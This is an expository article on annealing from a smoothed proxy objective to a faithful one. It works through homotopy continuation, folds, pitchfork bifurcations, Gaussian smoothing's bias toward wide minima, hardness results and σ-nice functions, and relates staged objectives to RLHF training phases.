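# Annealing from a smooth proxy to a faithful objective: when the path keeps the true optimum, and what this implies for staged rewards in RLHF

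## What it means to anneal from a proxy to a faithful objective

Annealing from a proxy to a faithful objective means solving an easier stand-in for a hard optimisation problem, then gradually changing the stand-in into the real problem, starting each stage from the previous solution. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation* (Mobahi and Fisher, 2015) lists uses in image deblurring, data clustering, robot navigation and about two dozen other tasks. Language model training is now somewhat similar, since developers train a model on one measure of quality and later on another. Whether the mathematics of annealing applies to this practice depends on its assumptions.

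### Objectives, minima and blurring

An objective, or cost function, assigns a number to every candidate solution. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) describes it as a quantitative measure of the "goodness" of some complex system. By the usual convention, lower is better. With one adjustable quantity x, the objective is a curve, and with thousands it is a high-dimensional landscape. A global minimum is a point with the lowest value anywhere, while a local minimum need only be lower than the points around it. Most practical methods move downhill from a starting point, and the starting points that lead to a given minimum make up its basin of attraction.

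A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also global, so it hardly matters where the search starts. Useful objectives are often far from convex. *Visual Reconstruction* (Blake and Zisserman, 1987) studies how to fit an elastic string, which may break in places, to a row of N data intervals. This problem has in general one local minimum for each pattern of breaks, 2^N in all, and a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in one of them because it cannot detect a deeper minimum beyond the next rise.

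The faithful objective is the function whose optimum we want. A proxy, or surrogate, is an easier function that we optimise in its place. A common way to build a proxy is to blur the faithful objective.

The curve f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x has a shallow valley at x ≈ 0.96, where f(x) ≈ −0.71, and a deeper one at x ≈ −1.04, where f(x) ≈ −1.31. A hump near x = 0.08 separates them, so a downhill search from x = 1.5 ends in the shallow valley. Smoothing replaces the height at each point with a Gaussian-weighted average of the heights around it, where the standard deviation s is the smoothing width. For this curve, smoothing exactly changes −2x² to (6s² − 2)x², adds a constant and leaves the other terms unchanged. At s ≈ 0.58 the x² term vanishes and the curve is convex, with its one minimum at x ≈ −0.42. As s is then reduced in steps, the minimum moves to −0.61 at s = 0.5, to −0.94 at s = 0.25 and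 to −1.04 at s = 0, where the curve is the original again. The shallow valley has reappeared by s = 0.25, but a search that has followed the minimum is already on the other side of the hump.

The tutorial *Multi-Resolution Methods and Graduated Non-Convexity* also warns that smoothing may remove the desired global minimum when the important features are fine. Too little smoothing may fail to steer the search away from a poor minimum. Li, Wu and Zhang (2023) illustrate this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization* with a search that began on a mildly smoothed curve and stopped in the same poor valley as a search with no smoothing.

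Mathematicians call a continuous family of objectives like this one a homotopy. The parameter t indexes the family, with the proxy at t = 0 and the faithful objective at t = 1 (many papers reverse this). Continuation means solving the objectives in order, starting each from the previous solution. The solution path is the curve that the solution traces as t changes. The schedule is the rule for when and by how much the objective changes; in the example, it is the list of widths 0.58, 0.5, 0.25, 0.

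### Where the idea comes from

*Numerical Continuation Methods* (Allgower and Georg, 1990) traces continuation to Poincaré and Klein in the 1880s and to Bernstein in 1910. Leray and Schauder turned it into a general result of topology in 1934. The use of deformations to solve systems of nonlinear equations goes back at least to Lahaye, also in 1934.

In that tradition the task was to solve equations, which is a different matter from finding the lowest point of a landscape. The NEOS Guide's *Homotopy Methods*, a page in an online reference on optimisation, has the standard construction. To solve f(x) = 0, define

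h(x, λ) = λ f(x) + (1 − λ)(x − x₀)

and follow the solution of h = 0 as λ goes from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the answer is x₀, which one chose oneself, and at λ = 1 it solves the hard problem. Any solution will do, so arriving is enough. In minimisation arriving is not enough, because the path may arrive at a poor minimum. Mobahi and Fisher caution against confusing the two settings. The theory of homotopy continuation for finding all the roots of a system is rich, and in principle one could find every point where the slope is zero and compare the heights. But the number of such points can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and continuation for optimisation follows just one of them.

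Blake and Zisserman brought the idea to computer vision in 1987 as graduated non-convexity, which starts from a convex approximation of the cost and restores the true cost in steps. They presented it as an alternative to simulated annealing, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had published four years earlier and from which the word "annealing" comes. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1993) explains that the method imitates the slow cooling of a solid, which freezes in a state of minimum energy if all goes well. The cost function stays fixed while the search makes random uphill moves to escape poor local minima, and a "temperature" that falls over time controls how random the search is. Continuation instead changes the cost function and adds no noise.

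Simulated annealing has an exact guarantee. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* shows that if the temperature falls as c/log(1 + t), where t is the running time, the search converges in probability to the global minima if and only if c is at least the depth, suitably defined, of the deepest local minimum that is not global. This cooling is slow, since halving the temperature requires roughly squaring the running time. The theorem also assumes random moves on a fixed function, so it does not apply to a method that makes no random moves and keeps changing the function.

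### Proxies that share the optimum, and proxies that do not

Some proxies need no annealing, because their optimum is already an optimum of the faithful objective. The best-studied case is classification into two classes, where the faithful objective is the error rate. Its underlying 0–1 loss is a step function with no slope to follow, so learning algorithms instead minimise a surrogate loss φ of the margin, which is the classifier's score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call φ classification-calibrated if, whenever one label is likelier than the other, forcing the score to have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest attainable expected loss. They proved that φ is calibrated exactly when driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum. A convex φ is calibrated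 exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The hinge loss of support vector machines and the exponential loss of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost both meet this condition. To show that convexity alone is not enough, Bartlett and colleagues give a convex, decreasing loss with a kink at zero. When the positive label has a probability between one third and one half, the best score under that loss is exactly zero, which favours neither label. The general name for the property is *Fisher consistency*. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) gives the current formulation, which requires the surrogate's minimiser over the whole population to recover the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible. Both results assume unlimited data, and Bartlett and colleagues also allow every measurable function as a classifier. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel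 Consistency Theory*, points out that this kind of consistency is no longer relevant once the learner must choose from a restricted class, such as linear models, and derives bounds that depend on the class.

A blurred objective usually gives less than this. At best, its minimum is near the right one, in the sense that it falls inside the basin of attraction of the faithful global minimum. In the example above, the blurred minimum at −0.42 lies to the left of the hump, so a search could switch straight from there to the original curve and still descend to −1.04. The intermediate widths are then only a precaution in case the blurred minimum falls outside the basin.

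Other proxies have their optimum in the basin of a worse minimum of the faithful objective, so an abrupt switch to that objective leaves the search in the wrong basin. Basins move and merge as an objective changes, so a gradual path may carry the solution to the right one, depending on the intermediate stages. The proxy's value can't be used to predict whether this will happen, because a search can minimise the proxy perfectly in either case.

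### Does the path exist, where does it end, and is the last objective the right one?

People often run these three questions together, and a good answer to one of them settles neither of the others.

Whether the path exists is the most technical question. Mobahi and Fisher define the path as a continuous curve of stationary points, where the slope is zero, starting at the minimiser of the easy problem. Such a curve may not exist or be unique. Both are guaranteed if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, stays invertible all along the curve. At a singular point, where the Hessian is not invertible, the path may end, turn back or branch. The NEOS Guide describes how equation solvers can follow a path that turns back by letting λ decrease for a while. The basic minimisation algorithm only increases λ. At each step it takes whatever local minimum the next search finds, so it returns an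 answer whether or not a continuous path exists.

Even when a path exists, it can end at a poor minimum, for instance because another minimum became lower along the way. Mobahi and Fisher say that the method generally does not provide a global minimum, although in practice it often finds a better local one than ordinary gradient descent. Li and colleagues proved that as the smoothing vanishes, the global minimisers of the smoothed problems converge to global minimisers of the original. But the theorem requires a global minimiser, or nearly one, at every stage. A search that starts from the previous solution is only guaranteed to find a local one, and a method that could find the global minimum at every stage would hardly need the path.

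Theorems about paths can't answer the last question, because they take the function at t = 1 as given. Blake and Zisserman's sequence ends at the true objective by construction, since they wrote that objective down before they approximated it. One can argue about whether an elastic string that sometimes snaps is a good model of edges in an image, but that model at least has a formula. Nobody has a formula for a helpful and honest answer to an arbitrary question.

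### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the missing formula with people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline, which starts with a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers first fine-tune this model on example answers so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score every answer, usually on the assumption that the chance that people will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

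The reward model then replaces the human judges. The language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. At this stage the language model is called the policy, because it assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. An episode usually consists of one prompt and one complete answer. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training procedure later work followed, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

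Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it stood before this phase. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: draw answers from π, take the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under π than under π_ref, and average. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of departing. InstructGPT's developers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied this penalty at every token, or piece of a word, to limit overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising while the true quality of the answers falls. RLHF looks for a maximum where the earlier examples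 looked for a minimum, but changing the sign of the objective turns one into the other.

Lambert calls the score a proxy reward for human preferences. So RLHF uses a proxy from the start, and it may use several in a row when developers train in phases.

The kind of reward is one of several things that can change between phases. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, starts with instruction tuning on about a million examples, followed by preference tuning on about a million pairs. It then uses reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, where a program can check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. This last phase brings the objective closer to what people want for those prompts, but no such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice.

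Developers can also retrain the reward model. In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, a reward predictor kept learning from human comparisons while an agent learned to play Atari games, so the objective changed during training. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds, mostly without published details. In each new round, developers can keep the old reference policy or replace it with the current policy, which is called a reference reset.

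A developer can also stage the weights in the objective, changing β or other coefficients from one phase to the next. InstructGPT's objective, for example, had an extra term for predicting ordinary text, with its own coefficient. Gradually lowering β comes closest to a textbook homotopy. When β is very large, the best policy is practically the reference policy, which is known in advance, just as x₀ is in the NEOS Guide's formula. As β falls, the reward counts for more. By contrast, swapping one reward model for another without blending them makes the objective jump by the full difference between the two.

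## How a solution path can lose the best solution

A search that follows a homotopy can lose the best solution in two ways. The path may break, which causes a visible jump, or another minimum may become lower while the path continues smoothly, in which case nothing in the search looks wrong. Both can happen even with functions of a single variable.

### When the path continues

Let g(x, t) be the family of objectives, where x contains n adjustable quantities. A stationary point at t solves ∇g(x, t) = 0, a system of n equations in n unknowns. *Lectures on Numerical Methods In Bifurcation Problems* (Keller, 1986) proves a version of the implicit function theorem that gives conditions for a solution to persist when t changes slightly. If x₀ is a solution at t₀, the Hessian of g with respect to x is invertible there, and both ∇g and the Hessian are continuous nearby, then every t close enough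 to t₀ has exactly one solution x(t) close to x₀, and x(t) varies continuously with t. Applying the theorem again from each new point extends the path as long as the Hessian stays invertible.

The theorem is local, so it rules out a second solution close by, but a much deeper minimum could still form farther away even while its conditions hold. The solution being followed does remain a minimum as long as its Hessian stays invertible. At such a minimum, all the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are positive. They change continuously, so the minimum can't turn into a saddle or a maximum before one of them reaches zero.

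Differentiating ∇g(x(t), t) = 0 with respect to t gives the velocity of the solution:

∇²g · dx/dt = −∂(∇g)/∂t

This is the Davidenko equation, and predictor–corrector methods use it to follow the path. The predictor solves this linear system for dx/dt and steps along the tangent. The corrector then holds t at its new value and applies Newton's method until the point is back on the path.

Optimisers often skip the tangent step and start a local search from the old solution. Zaslavskiy, Bach and Vert (2013), in *A Path Following Algorithm for the Graph Matching Problem*, do this to pair up the vertices of two graphs, and they treat this method as a special case of the predictor–corrector approach. Their algorithm, PATH, doubles the increment in t while the objective at the current point changes by less than a tolerance, and halves it when the change is larger.

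Keller also derives the step size the theorem guarantees. If the Hessian doesn't depend directly on t, the guaranteed step is 1/(4M²K₀K₁), where M is the size of the inverse Hessian, K₀ measures how fast the gradient changes with t, and K₁ measures how fast the Hessian changes with x. As the Hessian approaches singularity, M grows without limit and the steps shrink towards zero. Keller notes that shrinking steps are the first sign of trouble.

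### Overtaking and folds in a tilted double well

In the function f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + hx, h tilts the curve. We raise h from −1. The stationary points satisfy x³ − x + h = 0, and the curvature is 3x² − 1. At h = −1 the curve has a single minimum, at x ≈ 1.32, so the starting point is easy to find. The table shows how that minimum changes as h rises.

| h | Followed minimum | Its height | Other minimum | Its height |
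|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.32 | −1.43 | none | – |
| −0.2 | 1.09 | −0.46 | −0.88 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | −0.06 | −1.09 | −0.46 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.08 | −1.15 | −0.66 |
| 0.4 | gone | – | −1.16 | −0.68 |

At h = 0, the minimum being followed is at x = 1 and its velocity is −1/(3x² − 1) = −1/2. To reach h = 0.1, the predictor–corrector method first moves to x = 0.95, and one Newton correction then gives x = 0.9457, within 0.0001 of the true minimum.

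The other minimum first appears at h ≈ −0.385, as a flat spot at x ≈ −0.58, far higher than the followed minimum. As long as the followed minimum is the global one, any new minimum must start at least as high. Zaslavskiy and colleagues prove that new minima in their graph problem start strictly worse than the one PATH is following, but note that they may become better as the parameter increases further. In the tilted well, the left minimum overtakes the right one at h = 0.

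Suppose the faithful objective is the curve at h = 0.2. The search finishes at x ≈ 0.88, at a height of −0.06, while the global minimum near x = −1.09 has a height of −0.46. The curvature stays above 1.3 along the whole path, so Mobahi and Fisher's Hessian condition for a unique continuous path holds. A finer schedule would follow this path more accurately but still end at the wrong minimum.

Overtaking also occurs in engineering design. De Weer and Deckers (2026), in *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume*, computed the best shapes for a loaded cantilever at different trade-offs between stiffness and material. A single beam overtakes a two-bar design once the designer tolerates enough flexibility. Their method imposes a minimum size on every hole, so no hole can shrink smoothly to nothing, and a continuation that starts with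 one layout can't gradually change to the other.

If h rises beyond 0.2, the right-hand minimum moves left and flattens until it meets the hump at x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, when h = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385. At this point, called a fold, the curvature is zero and the two stationary points merge and disappear. Near the fold, Keller's step formula allows each step to cover only about half of the remaining distance in h, so a tracker restricted to these guaranteed steps never gets past it. A plain local search with a fixed step does, and slides from 0.58 to the only minimum left, near −1.15, a drop of 0.75 in height. So if the faithful objective were the curve at h = 0.5, the break in the path would improve the endpoint by sending the search to the global minimum.

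Lowering h again doesn't immediately undo the jump, because the search now follows the left minimum until that minimum disappears at h ≈ −0.385. The search then jumps back to the right. Between −0.385 and 0.385, the answer depends on whether h entered that range from above or below. This is hysteresis, the simplest form of the path dependence that researchers also look for in trained policies. A schedule can use it to reach the correct answer. For example, raising h to 0.4 and then lowering it to 0.2 leaves the search at the correct minimum, −1.09.

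An equation solver need not jump at a fold at all. Doedel (2006), in *Numerical Analysis of Nonlinear Equations*, describes Keller's pseudo-arclength continuation, which treats the parameter as one more unknown. In place of a fixed increase in h, it requires a fixed advance Δs along the tangent to the curve:

(x₁ − x₀)·ẋ₀ + (h₁ − h₀)·ḣ₀ = Δs

where the dots mark the direction of travel. At a fold the extended system is still invertible, so the solver goes round the bend, with h now falling. In the tilted well it would follow the hump back down to h ≈ −0.385, turn there, and come up again along the left minimum. On the way it would cross h = 0.2 three times, at x ≈ 0.88, 0.21 and −1.09, and could compare all three. That works because all the stationary points of this family lie on one connected curve, which a larger problem need not share.

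Other singular points can stop even this method. Li and Dankowicz (2019), in *Optimization with Equality and Inequality Constraints Using Parameter Continuation*, minimise a quadratic function of two variables under two inequality constraints. Starting from (3, 1), their solver fails to converge at a singular point because the only other branch there turns more than 90 degrees from the direction of arrival. Starting from (−4, 0), the solver crosses another singular point and eventually reaches the minimum.

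The endpoint also depends on the homotopy, and for the same faithful objective one homotopy can finish at the global minimum while another does not. Keller studies the cubic −u³ + λ₁u + λ₂ as a model of a population that exchanges members with a neighbouring region. The tilted well is the slice λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = −h. In the plane of the two parameters, the folds lie on the curve λ₁³ = 27λ₂²/4, which has a cusp at the origin. Raising h at λ₁ = 1 crosses this curve. Another route starts outside the curve, with λ₁ negative and h already at 0.2, and then raises λ₁ to 1. The minimum moves left continuously to −1.09, and the inferior minimum on the right appears only when λ₁ reaches about 0.65. Gaussian smoothing follows exactly this second route, because blurring the tilted well with width s has the effect of setting λ₁ = 1 − 3s².

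### Branching

With no tilt, the cusp is f(x) = x⁴/4 + λx²/2. As λ falls through zero, the only minimum, at x = 0, becomes a maximum, and two new minima appear at ±√(−λ). The curvature at the origin is λ, so the Hessian is singular at λ = 0, where the path splits in three. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation because a plot of the stationary points against λ looks like a pitchfork.

Exact gradient descent started at x = 0 would stay there, on top of the new hump, but any rounding error or random noise pushes it to one side. The two minima are equally deep at first, but a later change in the objective can make the side matter. If λ falls to −1 and then a tilt of h = 0.2 sets in, a search that went left finishes at −1.09 and one that went right is stuck at 0.88. With even a slight tilt from the beginning, the path would not have branched and the search would have gone left every time.

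*Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) states that under mild conditions of smoothness and integrability, Gaussian smoothing guarantees that the path exists and is unique. It does not mention the Hessian. But smoothing the untilted well x⁴/4 − x²/2 produces the pitchfork exactly, with λ = 3s² − 1, and one path becomes three at s ≈ 0.58. Because x = 0 remains stationary throughout, a continuous curve of stationary points still exists, but it ends on a maximum. Uniqueness needs the invertibility condition that Mobahi and Fisher include.

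In the pitchfork above, the new minima grow out of the old one, so a search that picks a branch moves smoothly. De Weer and Deckers describe a more abrupt kind of pitchfork, called subcritical. With the sign of their parameter reversed to match the example here, the function is x⁶/3 − x⁴/2 + λx². The minimum at x = 0 disappears as λ falls to zero, but no new minimum is nearby, so the search jumps to x = −1 or 1. Those outer minima had existed since λ fell to 1/4 and had been lower than the central one since λ fell below 3/16. If λ then rises, the search stays at an outer minimum until λ reaches 1/4. De Weer and Deckers found breaks of this kind in their cantilever curves, where a symmetric design lost its stability and the optimiser moved to an asymmetric one. They identify such breaks by the jumps and hysteresis.

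### Why Gaussian smoothing favours wide wells

Smoothing led to the better minimum in the tilted well, whose two minima have similar widths. It does worse when the best minimum is narrow. For example, a flat landscape might have two Gaussian dips, one with depth 1 and width 0.1 at x = 2, and the other with depth 0.5 and width 1 at x = −2. The global minimum is in the narrow dip.

Convolving one Gaussian with another adds their squared widths and preserves the area. A well of width w therefore becomes a well of width √(w² + s²), and its depth shrinks by the factor

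w / √(w² + s²)

At s = 0.1 the narrow well has lost 30% of its depth and the wide one almost nothing, so their depths are 0.71 and 0.50. At s ≈ 0.18 both have a depth of 0.49. For any larger s the wide well is deeper. At s = 0.5, for example, the narrow well has a depth of 0.20 and the wide one 0.45.

The continuation starts at s = 2, where the blurred curve has a single minimum, at about −1.83, that local search finds from any starting point. As s falls, this minimum moves towards −2. The narrow well reappears as a separate minimum at s ≈ 1.1, on the other side of a hump, and becomes deeper than the wide one at s ≈ 0.18. The search still ends at x = −2, which is half as deep as the global minimum. Lowering s more slowly doesn't help, because the minimum being followed is the global one from s = 2 down to s ≈ 0.18, and its curvature never vanishes.

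This happens because the slope of the blurred function at a point is the mean of the original slopes around it, weighted only by distance and not by how good the objective is there. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) emphasises this and proposes smoothing in the space of probabilities instead. When s is large compared with both widths, the depth of a blurred well is nearly proportional to its original depth times its width. That product is 0.1 for the narrow well and 0.5 for the wide one.

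This gets much worse in higher dimensions. For round wells in d dimensions, the factor is raised to the power d, so with d = 10 and s = 0.1 the narrow well keeps only 1/32 of its depth. The crossover falls to s ≈ 0.04 for d = 10 and to about 0.012 for d = 100, roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The narrow well has the advantage only when the blur is far smaller than the well, and a blur that small does nothing to guide a search towards the well from a distance.

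Whether this is a defect depends on the goal. Lin and colleagues cite work that deliberately stops at an intermediate width, because a smoothed solution may perform better on new data than the exact minimum of a training objective. But if the function at t = 1 is the faithful objective, the wide well is the wrong answer.

One remedy, used in *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (2024), is to apply a power transformation to the objective before smoothing it, which exaggerates the difference between the best point and the rest. In the example, raising the depths to the fourth power while keeping them negative leaves the narrow well at depth 1 and reduces the wide one to 1/16. The narrow well is then deeper at every s. In ten dimensions, the power would have to be at least 34. The right power depends on the depths and widths of the wells, which are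 unknown before the search. The paper also notes that a faster variant of Gaussian smoothing, which updates x and the width together in a single loop, guarantees only a local optimum.

### Following every path at once

All the failures so far come from following one minimum and ignoring the rest. For a polynomial objective, we can instead compare all the stationary points, because a long-established method follows every solution of a system of polynomial equations.

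The method starts from a second system G(z) = 0 that has known solutions, and at least as many of them as the target system F(z) = 0. It then follows every solution of

γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z) = 0

from t = 0 to t = 1, where γ is a random complex number. *Polynomial Equations* (2022) gives a small example. The target is (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and the start system is x³ − 1 = 0, whose solutions are the three complex cube roots of 1. As t increases, the three roots travel along separate curves to 1, 2 and 3.

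The random γ helps the path avoid singular points. In the tilted well, the folds are at h = ±0.385, and a real h moving from −1 to 0.5 must pass through both. If h can take complex values, the path can go around them, and the three solutions of x³ − x + h = 0 stay distinct all the way. In general, the singular parameter values form a set so thin that a randomly chosen complex path misses it with probability one. The method then finds all isolated complex solutions, whatever the shape of the landscape. It compares the heights of the minima only at the end, so it still identifies the lowest one if their order changes along the path. For h = 0.2, it returns the solutions 0.88, 0.21 and −1.09, with heights of −0.06, 0.02 and −0.46.

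The drawback is the number of paths. The simplest start system has as many solutions as the product of the degrees of the equations, d₁·d₂·…·d_N, and *Paramotopy* (2018) notes that this is the number of paths regardless of how many solutions the target has. An objective of degree four in n variables gives n cubic equations and so 3ⁿ paths, which is 59,049 for ten variables and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Some paths yield nothing useful. *Homotopy Iterators* (2025) illustrates a case in which one path runs off to infinity, another is redundant, and a third approaches a solution that is not isolated. Many of the remaining paths lead to complex solutions, which an optimiser cannot use. The numerical tracking can also go wrong when two paths pass close to each other.

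Within these limits, *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the method to compute every critical point of a distance-minimisation problem. In *Continuation Method for PDE-Constrained Global Optimization*, Baayen, Piovesan and VanderWees (2018) needed to control pumping stations in a Dutch canal system in real time. They judged that tracking all the solutions would take too much computation, so they followed only one, which required them to prove special properties of their problem.

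### Why no cheap homotopy can always succeed

For every objective f with a global minimum at x*, there is a homotopy whose single path reaches x*. One example is (1 − t)|x − x*|² + t·f(x), which has its global minimum at x* for every t, so the path stays at x*. But writing down this homotopy requires knowing x*. The useful question is whether we can build a good homotopy from f itself with a reasonable amount of computation.

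Computational complexity gives a strong reason to think not. Take the problem of splitting n whole numbers a₁, …, a_n into two groups with equal sums. It belongs to the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input; a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all. Now consider the objective

F(x) = Σ(xᵢ² − 1)² + (Σ aᵢxᵢ)²

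The first sum is zero only if every xᵢ is +1 or −1, which assigns each number to one of two groups. The second term is zero only if the two groups have equal sums. So the global minimum of F is zero exactly when an equal split exists. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the choice (1, 1, −1) gives zero, while no choice does for 1, 2 and 4. When there is no equal split, F is at least 1/(1 + A²), where A is the sum of the numbers, so modest precision is enough to tell the two cases apart.

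Unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can turn every polynomial of degree four into a homotopy whose path always ends at the global minimum and can be tracked in a polynomial number of steps. Applied to F, such an algorithm would let us solve the splitting problem, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Gaussian smoothing is a good test because it takes very little computation for a polynomial. Apart from constants, smoothing F adds 6s²Σxᵢ². For s ≥ 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 the result is convex with its minimum at x = 0, so the starting problem is easy. The difficulty all comes at s = 1/√3, where the curvature at the origin vanishes in every direction that keeps Σ aᵢxᵢ at zero, a space of n − 1 dimensions. The single path then splits into many branches, which correspond to different ways of grouping the numbers. Up to that point the minimiser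 has stayed at the origin, so it carries no information about which grouping is right.

Trackability is also a real assumption. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, studied homotopies for finding equilibria of games and fixed points, which are points that a function maps to themselves. A theorem of Browder guarantees a continuous path from the known solution of an easy problem to some solution of the hard one. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) notes that, to follow such a path, "it may be necessary for t to go down as well as up". Goldberg and colleagues constructed examples in which the direction reverses exponentially many times. They also proved that finding the particular solution at the end of the path is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as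 any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Finding some equilibrium of a game, by any method, belongs to a class thought to be much easier, so requiring the solution at the end of a given path can make a problem harder. These results concern equation solvers that follow the path through its reversals. A minimiser that only increases t avoids the reversals by jumping, and so loses the connection with the starting point.

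The hardness argument concerns the worst case, so a path can still succeed on particular problems. Graph matching is an example, since no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Zaslavskiy and colleagues' algorithm, PATH, blends a convex version of the cost into a concave one that has the same global minimum as the original problem. They give one small case in which PATH finds the best matching and another in which it fails. They also show that if the global minimum of the blended cost at any stage is a valid one-to-one matching, it is the best matching for the original problem. When this happens while the cost is still convex, the result comes with a proof of optimality for that pair of graphs, though this can't be guaranteed in advance.

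We can guarantee in advance that the path keeps the best solution only if we restrict the class of problems to exclude objectives like F. One such class is the σ-nice functions, whose minima may move only a limited distance each time the smoothing is reduced.

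## Conditions that guarantee the path ends at the global optimum

To guarantee that the path ends at the global minimum, a theorem's assumptions must rule out both a broken path and an overtaken minimum. The theorems below use different assumptions to do this, and we compare them on two functions from the last section. The first is a flat landscape with two dips, one at x = 2 with depth 1 and width 0.1, and the other at x = −2 with depth 0.5 and width 1. Gaussian smoothing leads to the shallower dip. The second is the tilted well x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.2x, where smoothing leads to the global minimum.

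### σ-nice functions

Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, defined the σ-nice functions and proved that a continuation algorithm finds their global minimum. They blur f by averaging it over a ball of radius s around each point. In their notation δ is this smoothing width and σ is a curvature, although many other papers use σ for the width of a Gaussian. A function is σ-nice if two conditions hold for every s > 0:

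1. Each minimiser of the function blurred at width s has a minimiser for width s/2 within a distance of s/2.
2. Within a distance of 3s from its minimiser, the function blurred at width s is σ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least σ in every direction.

By the first condition, the minimiser moves by at most s/2, then s/4, then s/8 and so on, so the minimiser at width s is within s of the global minimum. The second condition allows poor local minima in f itself, but blurring must remove any that lie at distance r from the blurred minimiser by the time s exceeds r/3.

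The algorithm starts with s equal to half the diameter of the search region, a value at which the second condition makes the whole blurred problem convex. Each stage minimises the blurred function by stochastic gradient descent and then halves s. Stochastic gradient descent does not require computing the average over the ball, because the gradient of f at one random point of the ball equals, on average, the gradient of the blurred function.

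The proof is by induction over the stages. Suppose a stage at width s ends with the blurred function within σs²/32 of its minimum. By strong convexity, σ/2 times the squared distance to the minimiser is at most σs²/32, so the search point is within s/4 of the minimiser. The next minimiser is at most s/2 farther away, so it is within 3s/4 of the search point, which equals 1.5s′ for the new width s′ = s/2. The next stage searches only the ball of radius 1.5s′ around its starting point. This ball contains the new minimiser and lies entirely within 3s′ of it, where the new blurred function is strongly convex. The same argument then applies to that stage.

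A stage at width s takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ²s²). Each time the width is halved, the number of steps quadruples, so the last stage takes about three quarters of the total. If the slope of f never exceeds L, blurring changes its value by at most Ls, so an error of ε requires a final width proportional to ε. The total number of steps therefore grows as 1/(σ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the constants are large. For L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the explicit formula gives about 220 million steps before the logarithmic factor. If the algorithm can observe only the values of f and not its gradients, the rate worsens to d²/(σ²ε⁴) in d dimensions.

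The pair of dips breaks the first condition. Averaged over an interval, the two dips have equal depth at s ≈ 0.25. The minimiser is still near −2 when s = 0.26 and is at 2 when s = 0.13, so it has moved by 4, about thirty times the permitted distance.

The tilted well breaks the second condition, even though continuation succeeds on it. Averaging over an interval of radius s turns it into x⁴/4 − (1 − s²)x²/2 + 0.2x plus a constant. At s = 0.9 the minimiser is at −0.69, so the condition requires strong convexity from −3.39 to 2.01, but the blurred curve is concave between −0.25 and 0.25. The concave region hardly affects the search, which is already on the correct side and ends at −1.09. Niceness is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Hazan and colleagues had left open whether it is necessary for first-order methods in general. Niceness is also hard to verify, because a direct check requires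 the minimiser at every width, which is what the algorithm is used to find.

In their experiment, now mainly of historical interest, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 units on the MNIST handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often stalled at a high loss. They plotted the loss around one of these stall points in two directions, one of them towards the best weights they had found, and found that the point lay in a narrow valley. At a smoothing width of 3, the valley remained but the slope led slightly out of it, and at 7 the valley disappeared. When they restarted from a stall point with a fixed width, they made faster progress with large widths but reached a lower error with small ones. The full algorithm, starting at a width of 7, was faster than ordinary training and ended at a much better solution. However, two-dimensional slices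 cannot show that a loss in thousands of dimensions is σ-nice, and the best weights found need not be the global minimum.

### Weaker niceness

Sato and Iiduka (2023), in *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions*, replaced strong convexity by two weaker requirements. Let g be the blurred function, g* its lowest value and x* its minimiser. Within 3s of x*, they require

½|∇g|² ≥ μ₁(g − g*)  and  g − g* ≥ (μ₂/2)|x − x*|²

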